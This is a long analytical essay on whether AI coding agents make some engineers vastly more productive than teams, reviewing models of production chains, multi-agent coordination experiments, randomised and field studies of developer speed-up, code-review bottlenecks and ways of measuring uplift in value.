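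Testing weakens the assumption a good deal in software. Kremer considered production in stages, where workers can discard a spoiled item before putting more work into it. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and he added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. Programmers can usually keep the earlier work and repeat only the failed step. Suppose a test catches every mistake and the 0.80 engineer can retry each failed step once. The quality of each step rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96, and the chance of completing ten steps rises from 11 to 66 percent. That is higher than the better engineer's 60 percent without retries, and other members of a group can make the second attempts.

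So in programming, Kremer's chain is a serious obstacle mainly when tests miss a mistake. Karpathy's agent made such a mistake when it matched payments by email address, and a second try by someone who didn't understand the product wouldn't have helped.

### Work too large for one person

Some systems are too large for one engineer to build without AI tools. Brooks estimated that OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years, with more than 1,000 people working on it at the peak. He then imagined giving the job to ten excellent people, each seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, and assumed a further sevenfold gain because a small team has less to communicate. They would still have needed 5,000 / (10 × 7 × 7), or about 10 years, and one such person would have needed about a century.

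Knowledge, as well as labour, limits what one engineer can do. The economist Benjamin Jones argued that as a field grows, newcomers have to learn more before they can add anything, so they specialise more narrowly and rely on teams. He called this the burden of knowledge. In a 2009 study of inventors, he found that age at first invention, specialisation and teamwork had all increased over time. If he is right, a group of ordinary specialists can together know things that no single engineer does, however brilliant.

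*Against the Burden of Knowledge* objects that a new idea can make old learning unnecessary. Astronomers improved on Copernicus by replacing his circles with ellipses, and they didn't need the elaborate geometry of the older, Earth-centred system to do it. Similarly, a new programming language can make a whole set of software skills redundant. A new idea helps much less when the difficult knowledge comes from outside the program. Even a well-designed payroll system must follow the tax law of every country where it runs.

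These large systems show that one great engineer could not always have replaced the team. They don't show that a team of ordinary engineers can replace a great one, because the teams were not ordinary. Brooks said it was "far from the truth" to suppose that only mediocre programmers had built OS/360. Linus Torvalds started Linux on his own and still releases each version of the kernel.

### One designer with many agents

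Coding agents remove Brooks's main objection to a small, excellent team, which was that it would be too slow. If agents made each of the ten people in his example ten times as productive, the team would finish OS/360 in one year instead of ten. Agents also fill most of the supporting roles in Brooks's surgical team and remove the need for its secretaries.

Experiments with agents offer a cleaner test of Brooks's case for one designer than anything he had, because every worker can be a copy of the same model and so equally talented. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) assembled pairs of requests to change the same program. In some pairs, the requests conflicted. For example, one might ask for a list to ignore capitalization when sorting and the other for it to sort in descending order, so two agents would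 rewrite the same line in incompatible ways. In the other pairs, the two changes had to work together through a shared interface. The table gives the share of pairs for which Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, satisfied both requests.

| Arrangement | Conflicting requests | Requests that share an interface |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| One agent that delegates to two others | 58% | 77% |
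| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, exchanging messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

Having information about both requests mattered far more than the number of agents. In 58 percent of failures by agents working at the same time on conflicting requests, each half passed its own tests but no combination of the two passed both sets of tests. The gap would be smaller on everyday work because Mediratta and colleagues kept only conflicting pairs of requests whose separately written solutions failed when merged.

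Dividing coding work among more AI agents can lower the success rate, even when the instructions are clear. *The Specification Gap* (2026) found that splitting a piece of code between two agents lowered the success rate by 25 to 39 percentage points, and that the loss was about as large with full specifications as with vague ones. In *CooperBench* (2026), the success rate fell from 68.6 percent with two cooperating agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four.

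Brooks's remedy, the surgical team, did less well when tried with agents than it had with people. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) built such a team from specialised agents around a coordinator. The team's work was about as good as other arrangements produced and cost about as much, but it took longer.

All this favours putting one person in charge, but that person can be an ordinary engineer directing agents. A small group with agents also avoids most of the coordination overhead Brooks described. In the earlier example, no number of ordinary engineers could produce 20 units in a week. If agents make each of them five times as productive, five people can do it, with 10 pairs to coordinate. Nielsen (2026), in *The Mythical Agent-Month*, cites a report that a team of 6 with AI had delivered more value than a team of 26. The software trainer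 Jason Gorman, whom Nielsen quotes, said he would expect that "with or without AI". A team of 6 has 15 pairs to coordinate, compared with 325 in a team of 26.

The person in charge is now the scarce resource. Willison says he can produce code a hundred times as fast as before but can't keep up with that much of it, so companies still need teams to share the mental load. He also finds conceptual integrity harder to preserve, because a new feature takes five minutes and software accumulates additions that don't fit together. Wes McKinney, who created the data-analysis library pandas, reports the same difficulty in *The Mythical Agent-Month*, an essay that shares Nielsen's title. He says agents struggle once his projects reach about 100,000 lines, and separate sessions produce contradictory plans that a human has to reconcile. He thinks these problems may look quaint in two years, but he doubts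 that they come only from the limits of present technology. If better agents do remove them, everyone will be able to manage larger systems alone.

### More attempts and better steps

Agents also change a group's odds of matching an exceptional engineer when only the best attempt counts. In the table, 1,000 ordinary engineers try to match one who is four standard deviations above their average.

| Effect of AI | Chance that at least one attempt succeeds |
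|---|---|
| None, one attempt each | 3% |
| Each ordinary engineer makes 20 attempts | 47% |
| Ordinary attempts improve by one standard deviation | 74% |
| Everyone's attempts improve by one standard deviation | 3% |
| Only the exceptional engineer improves by one standard deviation | 0.03% |

A modest change in who benefits can thus make an exceptional engineer replaceable or nearly impossible to replace. The 47 percent figure is probably too high, because it is calculated as if the 20 attempts were independent, and attempts from the same model tend to be similar. Someone also has to pick the winner from 20,000 candidates, which may take as much judgement as producing it.

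When AI does a step equally well for everyone, it narrows the gap between engineers. Suppose agents complete nine of the ten steps at a quality of 0.95, whoever is using them. If an ordinary engineer does the last step at 0.80, the product succeeds 50 percent of the time. If the better engineer does it, the product succeeds 60 percent of the time, so the better engineer's advantage shrinks from a factor of 5.6 to 1.2. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, add that people can use the time they save to do the remaining steps better. How much time they save depends on the order of the steps. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show that AI is more useful when the steps it can do come one after another, because it can then do them as a single chain.

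The result is very different if ordinary engineers almost never get the last step right. If their quality on that step is 0.01, their product succeeds 0.6 percent of the time, and the better engineer is 95 times as likely to succeed, however well the agents do the other nine steps. Before AI, that engineer might have lacked the time or specialist knowledge for those nine steps. McKinney, for example, now produces large amounts of code in Go, a programming language he has never written by hand.

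The new-class claim is therefore most plausible when a product depends on a rare idea or a single coherent design, no test can show during development whether the design is good, and one person with agents can keep track of the whole product. A new programming language might qualify. The claim is implausible for clearing a backlog of bugs or translating a program that already has tests, because extra people and extra attempts both help with that work. It is also implausible for a payroll system that has to satisfy forty tax authorities, unless agents become reliable enough on tax law to replace the specialists, and then they would be just as reliable for an ordinary engineer.

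## Measuring the average gain, from single tasks to released software

Several calculations above assumed that agents make an engineer five or ten times as productive. Researchers have measured much smaller average gains. On single tasks, their results range from a slowdown of about a fifth to slightly more than a doubling of speed. In released software, they have found gains of 30 percent or less.

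The claim that AI creates a new class of engineer rests on comparing an exceptional engineer with ordinary engineers who also have AI. Average gains indicate how much those ordinary engineers improve, but they can't show how much the best engineers gain.

### Timing single tasks

The simplest way to measure the gain from AI is to give everyone the same task and let a randomly chosen half use it. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues did this in 2022 with GitHub Copilot, then only a coding assistant (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). They hired 95 freelancers, mostly from India and Pakistan, to write a small web server that passed twelve automatic tests, and paid them more for finishing sooner. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and the others took 161.

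The Copilot group took 55.8 percent less time, which makes it about 2.3 times as fast (161/71), not "55.8% faster" as Peng and colleagues described it. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 21 to 89 percent less time, or from 1.3 to 9 times as fast. The averages leave out the people who never finished. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

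A small web server is a textbook exercise, and Copilot's model had probably been trained on many of them. The gain was smaller on a harder task that resembled company work. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 96 Google engineers for *How much does AI impact development speed?* and estimated that AI reduced the time they spent on the task by about 21 percent, again with a wide confidence interval.

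Cui and colleagues studied developers doing their ordinary jobs. In field experiments with 4,867 developers at three companies, they randomly assigned access to a coding assistant. Developers with the assistant completed 26 percent more tasks a week, according to *Vibe Coding*, a review of the evidence by Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026). Field experiments are more realistic than set tasks, but they usually count pull requests or commits, and a developer can raise the count by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

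### Slower, but convinced they were faster

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, designed a trial that avoided this problem. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take. The researchers then randomly decided, task by task, whether the developer could use AI. They timed the tasks as originally listed, so dividing up the work afterwards could not change the result.

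The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the Claude models of early 2025. They took 19 percent longer with AI than without it. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24 percent, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Economists had predicted a saving of 39 percent, and machine-learning experts 38 percent.

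A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it. A developer who believed AI had saved 20 percent would have to think the task would otherwise have taken about 149 minutes. The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longer, so their main mistake was about the effect of AI. Peng's freelancers instead underestimated their gain, putting it at 35 percent when the measured gain was 56 percent. So we can't correct people's reports of their own speed-up by subtracting a fixed amount, because the reports may be too high or too low.

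Becker and colleagues also labelled screen recordings of 74 tasks in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. Their screens were also idle slightly more often. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

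The researchers found evidence for five causes of the slowdown. The developers were too optimistic about AI and used it where it didn't help. They already knew their own code very well. The projects were large, averaging over a million lines. The AI's output was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge about the projects that nobody had written down. All five causes would affect someone less if they were starting a small program from scratch, and Becker and colleagues said their results were consistent with large gains there.

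Willison (2025) suggested another cause, a steep learning curve. More than half of the developers had never used Cursor, and the only one with over 50 hours of practice did work faster with AI. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that people in earlier trials had gained from AI with no more practice. He also pointed out that developers who rely on AI for years may get worse at working without it, which would raise the measured uplift even if the AI had not improved.

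### Why the second trial broke down

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 on data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI than without it (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The 47 new developers took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

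METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that benefited most. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people. Among those who did take part, between 30 and 50 percent said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

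For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves half an hour on eight of them and nine hours on each of the other two, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 78, or 22 percent. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure a drop from 80 hours to 76, or only 5 percent.

Agents also made it hard to record how long a task took. A developer might start an agent on one task and work on something else until it finished, and it isn't obvious how much of that time belongs to the first task. Some developers also didn't finish some of the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

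Every remedy has a drawback. METR could assign the tasks itself, as Peng and colleagues did, but then it would no longer measure the work people choose. It could assign each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but even more of the AI enthusiasts would then decline to take part. METR also planned to use questionnaires and records of agents' work.

Michels and colleagues propose that AI speeds up work on new code but helps less with mature code or even slows it down, which would explain much of the disagreement between studies. METR's second trial doesn't support this idea. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones, yet they showed the smaller gain. But with so many tasks missing, that isn't strong evidence against the idea either.

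### Counting merged work

When people refuse to work without a tool, researchers can still compare those who adopt it with those who don't. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, did this at Microsoft, where engineers began using two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, on a large scale in January 2026. The researchers used data from the previous 15 months to see how closely the adopters' output had followed that of engineers who never used either agent. From that relationship, they estimated how many pull requests the adopters would have merged from January to April without the agents.

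The adopters merged 24 percent more than this estimate, with an interval from 14.5 to 33.7 percent. The gain was 29 percent in February and 20 percent in March and April, a decline that could be due to chance. When Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the agents had arrived in October 2025, they found no effect, as expected. Microsoft's engineers had been able to use older versions of Copilot for years, so the 24 percent is in addition to any gain from those.

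The main weakness is that engineers chose whether to adopt the agents. If those who did were also about to start busier projects, some of the 24 percent increase would have happened without agents. Murphy-Hill and colleagues therefore also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 50 percent more in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use one. But people also open their coding tools more often when they have a lot of code to write, so the agents' effect may be smaller than 50 percent. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two agents through GitHub.

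An average of this size could hide a few enormous gains. If 99 engineers out of 100 gained 15 percent and the other became ten times as productive, the average gain would be about 24 percent.

### From code to releases

A company can't sell a merged pull request. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the gain through to releases, which are versions of a program packaged for users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where most open-source programmers keep their code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who never visibly did and had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. They used the earlier year because by 2025 a developer with no visible sign of AI use might have been using it privately.

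The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A supervised agent works while the developer watches, and an autonomous agent does a task on its own and submits a finished pull request.

| Measure | Coding assistant | Supervised agent | Autonomous agent | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
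| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | cannot release | 1.3 times |

The most quoted figure for commits is the combined gain of about 180 percent. It is the sum of three separate estimates, 36, 109 and 34 percent, the first of which comes from people who adopted an assistant in 2022. Demirer and colleagues did not observe any single group of developers go through all three stages and reach a 180 percent gain.

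The figures are also averages of each developer's percentage change. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 percent, but their combined output rises only 11 percent. Since less active developers gained more in percentage terms, total output rose by a smaller percentage than the averages in the table.

People often try a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work, so the extra work could be mistaken for an effect of the tool. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, showed no lasting gain. People who started using Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any computer, made 23 percent more commits. Even if timing explains all of that increase, a bias of the same size would account for only a small part of the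 109 percent gain for supervised agents.

The gain shrinks at almost every stage because people still have to turn the code into something finished. Demirer and colleagues measure how easily code can replace human effort, using what economists call the elasticity of substitution. A value of 0 means extra code is useless without extra effort to match, while a value above 1 means a large supply of code can make up for a shortage of effort. They estimate a value of 0.25, which is close to 0, so extra code adds little unless human effort also increases.

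In their model, if human effort at the next stage stays the same, multiplying the amount of code by A multiplies that stage's output by (θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ). Here θ is how strongly the stage responds to a small increase in code, and ρ is (0.25 − 1)/0.25, or −3. Suppose θ is 0.5, so that 1 percent more code gives half a percent more output. Twice as much code then raises output by 21 percent, and ten times as much, or even an unlimited amount, raises it by about 26 percent, so most of the benefit comes from the first doubling. The model is a little too pessimistic because it keeps human effort fixed at each stage, whereas developers can move the hours they save on coding to the later stages.

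Counting releases could also understate the gain. A team that publishes a new version every month may put twice as much into each one and still make twelve releases a year. So Demirer and colleagues used downloads or the number of ratings to measure how much people used new programs on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose sharply on Apple's and Chrome's stores and slightly on Google Play, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four.

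This is a demanding test, since people have only so much time for apps, a better app may replace a worse one, and good new apps may take longer than three months to catch on. But the share of new apps that failed to find even a modest audience went up, which one would not expect if AI were helping developers make apps that suited people better. In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer mentions hearing that developers now finish a full day's work within minutes. That may well be true, but working faster doesn't necessarily produce apps that more people use.

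### Inside companies

Most professional software never appears in an app store or a public project. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) covers 718 companies, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The data cover about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, finished tasks and meetings.

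Companies adopted AI at different times, and Chen and Stratton used the late adopters to estimate what would have happened to the early ones without it. Suppose one company buys agents in March and another in September. By August, pull requests have risen from 100 to 130 a week at the first company and from 100 to 105 at the second. The second company's increase can't be due to agents, so the estimated effect is 30 − 5, or 25 pull requests a week. Economists call this method staggered difference-in-differences.

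The comparison assumes that, without AI, output at the early adopters would have changed in the same way as at the late ones. Chen and Stratton defend this by pointing out that security checks, legal approval and small pilots take much longer at some companies than at others, for reasons that have little to do with how fast the company is growing. The assumption would fail if companies tended to buy agents just before a big push to finish a product, but then finished work should have gone up too.

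Coding agents increased the lines of code that engineers added by 30 percent, commits by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. These figures are much lower than those from GitHub, partly because Chen and Stratton counted everyone at a company that had adopted agents, including people who hardly used them. They measured finished work by counting the tasks and projects that teams marked as complete. Both rose slightly, but the true effect could be zero, and the data rule out an increase above 12 percent. Pass-through, the share of the gain in code that turned into finished work, was therefore at most about 12/30, or 40 percent. Chen and Stratton also used machine learning to predict how long each task should take, and found no sign that teams were completing bigger tasks instead of more of them.

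They traced the loss to code review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and they sent back a larger share of changes for revision. A small increase in code can cause a large delay if reviewers are already busy. Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 100 pull requests a week and receive 90. If the number of requests rises by 23 percent, they receive about 111, and the backlog grows by 11 every week until they work faster, review less carefully or ask people to submit fewer requests.

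Company data collected by others also show longer reviews. Dubach's post *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* cites an analysis by Faros AI of 1,255 teams in June 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests and completed 21 percent more tasks, while review time rose by 91 percent. Michels and colleagues cite another data set in which review time rose by 441 percent. Such comparisons don't establish what AI caused, and their figures for the increase in review time differ widely.

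### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

If coding is a fraction f of the job and AI makes coding s times as fast, the whole job becomes 1/(1 − f + f/s) times as fast. Dubach's post also cites the consulting firm Bain's estimate that writing and testing code takes 25 to 35 percent of the work of producing software. If the share is 30 percent, instant coding would leave 70 percent of the work, so the whole job would be 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as fast.

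| Share of the job that is coding | Coding twice as fast | Coding ten times as fast | Instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.9 | 20 |

For faster coding alone to make an engineer ten times as productive, coding must take up at least 90 percent of the job, even if it becomes instant. Extra code can also make the rest of the job longer. If review takes a tenth of the time and grows by 91 percent, as in the Faros figures, instant coding speeds up the whole job by a factor of only 1.26.

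The programmer Colton Voege used this kind of argument in August 2025 to reassure engineers who felt left behind by claims of tenfold gains. He thought that AI might help many engineers do certain tasks 20 to 50 percent faster, but that bottlenecks keep the overall gain below 20 percent (quoted in Willison, 2025, *No, AI is not Making Engineers 10x as Productive*). Willison agreed with much of the argument but thought that engineers who knew how to use the tools would gain more than 20 percent.

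Voege and Willison disagreed less than this suggests. If coding is 30 percent of the job, Voege's estimate of a 20 to 50 percent speedup in coding makes the whole job 5 to 11 percent faster. Willison's estimate of a two- to fivefold speedup in typing code makes it 18 to 32 percent faster. Willison also thought that the rest of the work made a tenfold gain unrealistic in most cases.

Both wrote before agents became dependable, and the formula assumes that AI helps only with coding. An agent that also investigates bug reports, writes tests and drafts documentation increases f. If AI could speed up 95 percent of the job by a factor of 20, the whole job would go slightly more than 10 times faster. The formula also assumes that the job stays the same. When writing code takes almost no time, a team may build three versions of a feature and try them out instead of meeting to decide which to build.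 That removes work other than coding. The formula therefore limits the gain on old tasks done in the old way, but not the value of new tasks.

### Better models, similar output

If coding no longer holds up the work, a better coding model should make little difference. A US government order in June 2026 created a chance to test this by cutting off access to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, for 19 days. Most of its users went back to Claude Opus 4.8, which solved 69 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a standard programming test, compared with 80 percent for Fable 5.

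*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The share of pull requests that developers merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than during Fable 5's suspension, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. In the same study, developers who switched to newer models during 2026 merged 2.4 percent more pull requests a week than those who did not switch, with an interval from 4.9 percent fewer to 10.2 percent more.

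The share of pull requests merged had little room to rise, since the developers were already merging more than nine out of ten. The number merged each week has no such limit, but Hua compared only the week before a new model's release with the week after, and people may need longer to find harder work for it. Hua's own explanation is that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do.

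Demirer and colleagues, by contrast, found that the gain in commits among the first people to adopt Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released the earlier Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The two findings are compatible if Opus 4.5 made agents reliable enough for everyday tasks, and later models improved mainly on harder tasks that few people were giving them. An engineer who did give them harder tasks might have gained a lot from Fable 5, but Hua's method would hardly show it, because it counts a remarkable pull request the same as a trivial one.

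### Working alone

An engineer who works alone doesn't have to wait for a colleague's review, and many people who use agents already merge their code without one. Hua examined 2,019 pull requests in detail and found that their authors had merged 95 percent themselves and that 90 percent had no approval from anyone else. Half of all the pull requests in the study were merged within 30 minutes of being opened.

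A colleague's review takes time because the change waits in a queue, the reviewer has to work out what it is for and check it for mistakes, and the author and reviewer may disagree. Working alone removes the queue, the explanations and the disagreements, which could be most of the delay on a team with overloaded reviewers, but it does not remove the mistakes a reviewer would look for.

Reviewing code takes time that agents don't save. Suppose an engineer needs 20 minutes to read a pull request carefully. Reading Cherny's 259 pull requests from thirty days would then take almost three hours a day, which is possible. Reading Steinberger's 107 or so commits a day would take nearly nine hours, even at five minutes each. Michels and colleagues describe him running about a hundred agents at once without stopping to read the code.

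Skipping the review can be sensible if a program is for the engineer's own use or good tests cover everything that matters, because a mistake then does little harm and is easy to fix. It is risky when a mistake can do harm before anyone notices, as with the agent that matched payments to customers by email address. In such cases, the engineer appears faster on the day of the merge, but the engineer or the customers may have to deal with the consequences months later. Hua counted changes that developers reversed within 30 days and found too few to compare the newer models with the older ones. A count of reversals also misses bugs that nobody has found and bugs that someone fixed with a further change.

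A colleague's review is only one bottleneck. Somebody still has to decide what the program should do and whether it is ready. Many of the GitHub developers Demirer and colleagues studied presumably had no reviewer, yet the number of lines they changed rose far more than the number of versions they released.

AI may take over much of the checking too. According to *Agentic Code Review*, an agent now takes part in more than one in five code reviews on GitHub. If agents learn to catch the problems a careful colleague would catch, an engineer working alone will be able to get code reviewed without waiting for another person. Teams can use the same agents, though, so the solo engineer's remaining advantage would be not having to spend time explaining things to colleagues and settling disagreements.

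## Separating speed from value

An engineer who says that a day's work with AI "would have taken me ten times as long" without it may be right about the time and still have produced much less than ten times the value. Without AI, she would have spent the day on something else rather than spend ten days on the same work. The gain from AI is the difference in value between what she produced that day and what she would have produced without it. Many of the most impressive figures, including the Google engineer's year of work in an hour, are ratios of time and don't measure this difference.

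### Three measures of uplift

In May 2026, METR distinguished three ways to measure what AI adds. Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster AI makes the work a person would have chosen without it. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the work the person chooses once AI is available. Uplift in value is how many times more valuable the person's output becomes, allowing for the change of tasks. If people choose their tasks well, the three come in a fixed order:

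uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

In METR's first example, an engineer works eight hours a day and writes four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. She still spends half her day on each, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests. With AI, her old tasks would take 4 + 2 = 6 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 33 percent. Her new tasks take 8 hours and would have taken 4 + 8 = 12 without AI, an uplift of 50 percent. The uplift in value is between these two figures, depending on how well extra pull requests substitute for extra documents.

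In the second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. METR assumes that the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents written and pull requests completed, so she again splits her time equally between the two. Before AI she writes 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day, and afterwards 4 of each.

| Measure | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
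|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Uplift in value | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

Three different figures correctly describe how AI affects the engineer in the last column. Her work would have taken three times as long without AI. A researcher who timed her on her old tasks would find that AI made her only 1.67 times as fast, and her employer would get 2.24 times the value.

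The order follows from her choices. With AI, she could do 1.67 times as many of her old tasks in a day, so if she prefers a different mix, it must be worth at least 1.67 times her old day. Without AI, she could have done a third of her new tasks in a day. She chose something else, so her old day was worth at least a third of her new one, which means the value of her day at most tripled. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the full proof. Economists have had the same result for the cost of living since 1924. What people bought before and after prices changed sets limits on how much better or worse off they are.

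The proof assumes that people divide their time to maximize whatever they value, know how much AI helps with each task, and get twice the value from doing twice as much of everything. The second assumption is doubtful. People who misjudge AI as badly as the developers in METR's first trial did may shift towards the tasks on which it helps least. METR accepts that the order of the three measures can then reverse. The order can also reverse when people spend time on a task to learn how to use AI, since the benefit comes later.

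### Cadillac tasks

The largest gap between speed and value comes from work that a person does only because AI has made it quick. METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks". The image comes from *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, a draft by METR researcher Cunningham (2026), which compares AI to a change that makes a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota while other cars stay at their old prices. A Toyota driver who switches to a Cadillac gets a better car, but he hasn't saved the difference between the old prices, because he would never have paid it.

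Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code once Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in a single attempt. Each app took him minutes instead of the months it would have taken before, which felt like a huge increase in productivity. But he had written almost no personal software until then, even when earlier tools had already made it quicker, and they take this as evidence that the apps weren't worth much to him. For new tasks like these, the speedup can overstate the gain in value by any factor.

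Cunningham's own literature reviews show that the time saved on a task doesn't determine the task's value. Suppose ChatGPT does in five minutes a review that would have taken him eight hours. He then appears to do almost 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. But he would not have given up a whole day for the review without ChatGPT, so it is worth less than a day of his other work. He does give up five minutes for it, so it is worth at least five minutes of that work.

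A Cadillac task can still be valuable. In April 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic had put the work off, so it presumably thought the fixes were worth less than four years of an engineer's time, but they could have been worth one or two, which would be a very large return on the time spent supervising Claude. (They are weak evidence for the new-class claim, since 800 separate fixes are easy to share out among people.)

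### A speed-up on what share of the time?

To calculate the gain in output from a speed-up, one also has to know what share of the work it applies to, and whether that share was measured before or after people had AI. Cunningham considers a case where AI makes one kind of work five times as fast, and that work takes a tenth of a person's time. The gain in output depends on the elasticity of substitution between the faster work and the rest.

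| Elasticity | Gain if it took a tenth of the time before AI | Gain if it takes a tenth of the time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 26% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 8.7% |

At an elasticity of substitution of 0, each kind of work is useless without the other, so people spend less of their time on the kind that AI speeds up. If that work takes a tenth of their time now, it took more than a third before, and AI has freed many hours. At an elasticity of 2, people shift towards the faster work. If it takes a tenth of their time now, it took about 2 percent before, so they never spent most of the hours that AI appears to save on it.

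Estimates for the whole economy face the same difficulty. In 2025, Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory estimated from conversations with Claude that it raises productivity by roughly 17 percent. They combined a fivefold speed-up with the share of work for which people regularly use Claude, about 11 percent, and assumed an elasticity of 1. METR thinks the result is probably too high. The fivefold speed-up is for the requests people bring to Claude, such as translating a particular paragraph, but the calculation applies it to all work in the same official category, including the parts people still do themselves because Claude wouldn't help.

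### What people say about themselves

People report smaller gains from AI when asked about value instead of speed. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. For three questions about value, the median multiplier was between 1.4 and 2.

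METR had expected an even wider gap between speed and value. Its researchers give the example of an academic who uses AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the website takes a tenth of the week and AI doesn't speed up the rest, the academic's overall speed-up is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, but the week's work may be only slightly more valuable than it would have been without AI.

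One of the value questions compared individuals with groups by asking respondents how many copies of themselves, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. METR expected higher answers to this question than to one asking how many months respondents would need to deliver equally valuable work without AI, because a group has to divide the work and coordinate. The answers weren't clearly higher, so respondents may not have thought much about what working in a team of their own copies would be like.

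These are opinions, and METR gives reasons to discount them. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed took part, and those who did may have unusual views on AI. METR's own staff, who know how badly the developers in its first trial misjudged their speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. Respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. The developers in that trial were about as optimistic at about that time, and they were wrong. The median respondent would give up 29 percent of salary to keep AI tools for a month, which fits the belief that the tools are valuable, but METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers get much of the benefit.

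METR checked the respondents who claimed the most, which is the part of the survey most relevant to the 100x engineer. Seven had answered 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. METR looked at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain, unless they had far more valuable work that wasn't public. Two others described agents doing things that METR's researchers doubted agents could do. Another did seem to have agents producing an impressive amount, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity, not in value. METR had too little information to judge the remaining two. None of the seven was a clear case of ten times the value, but seven volunteers are a small sample and may not have included anyone exceptional.

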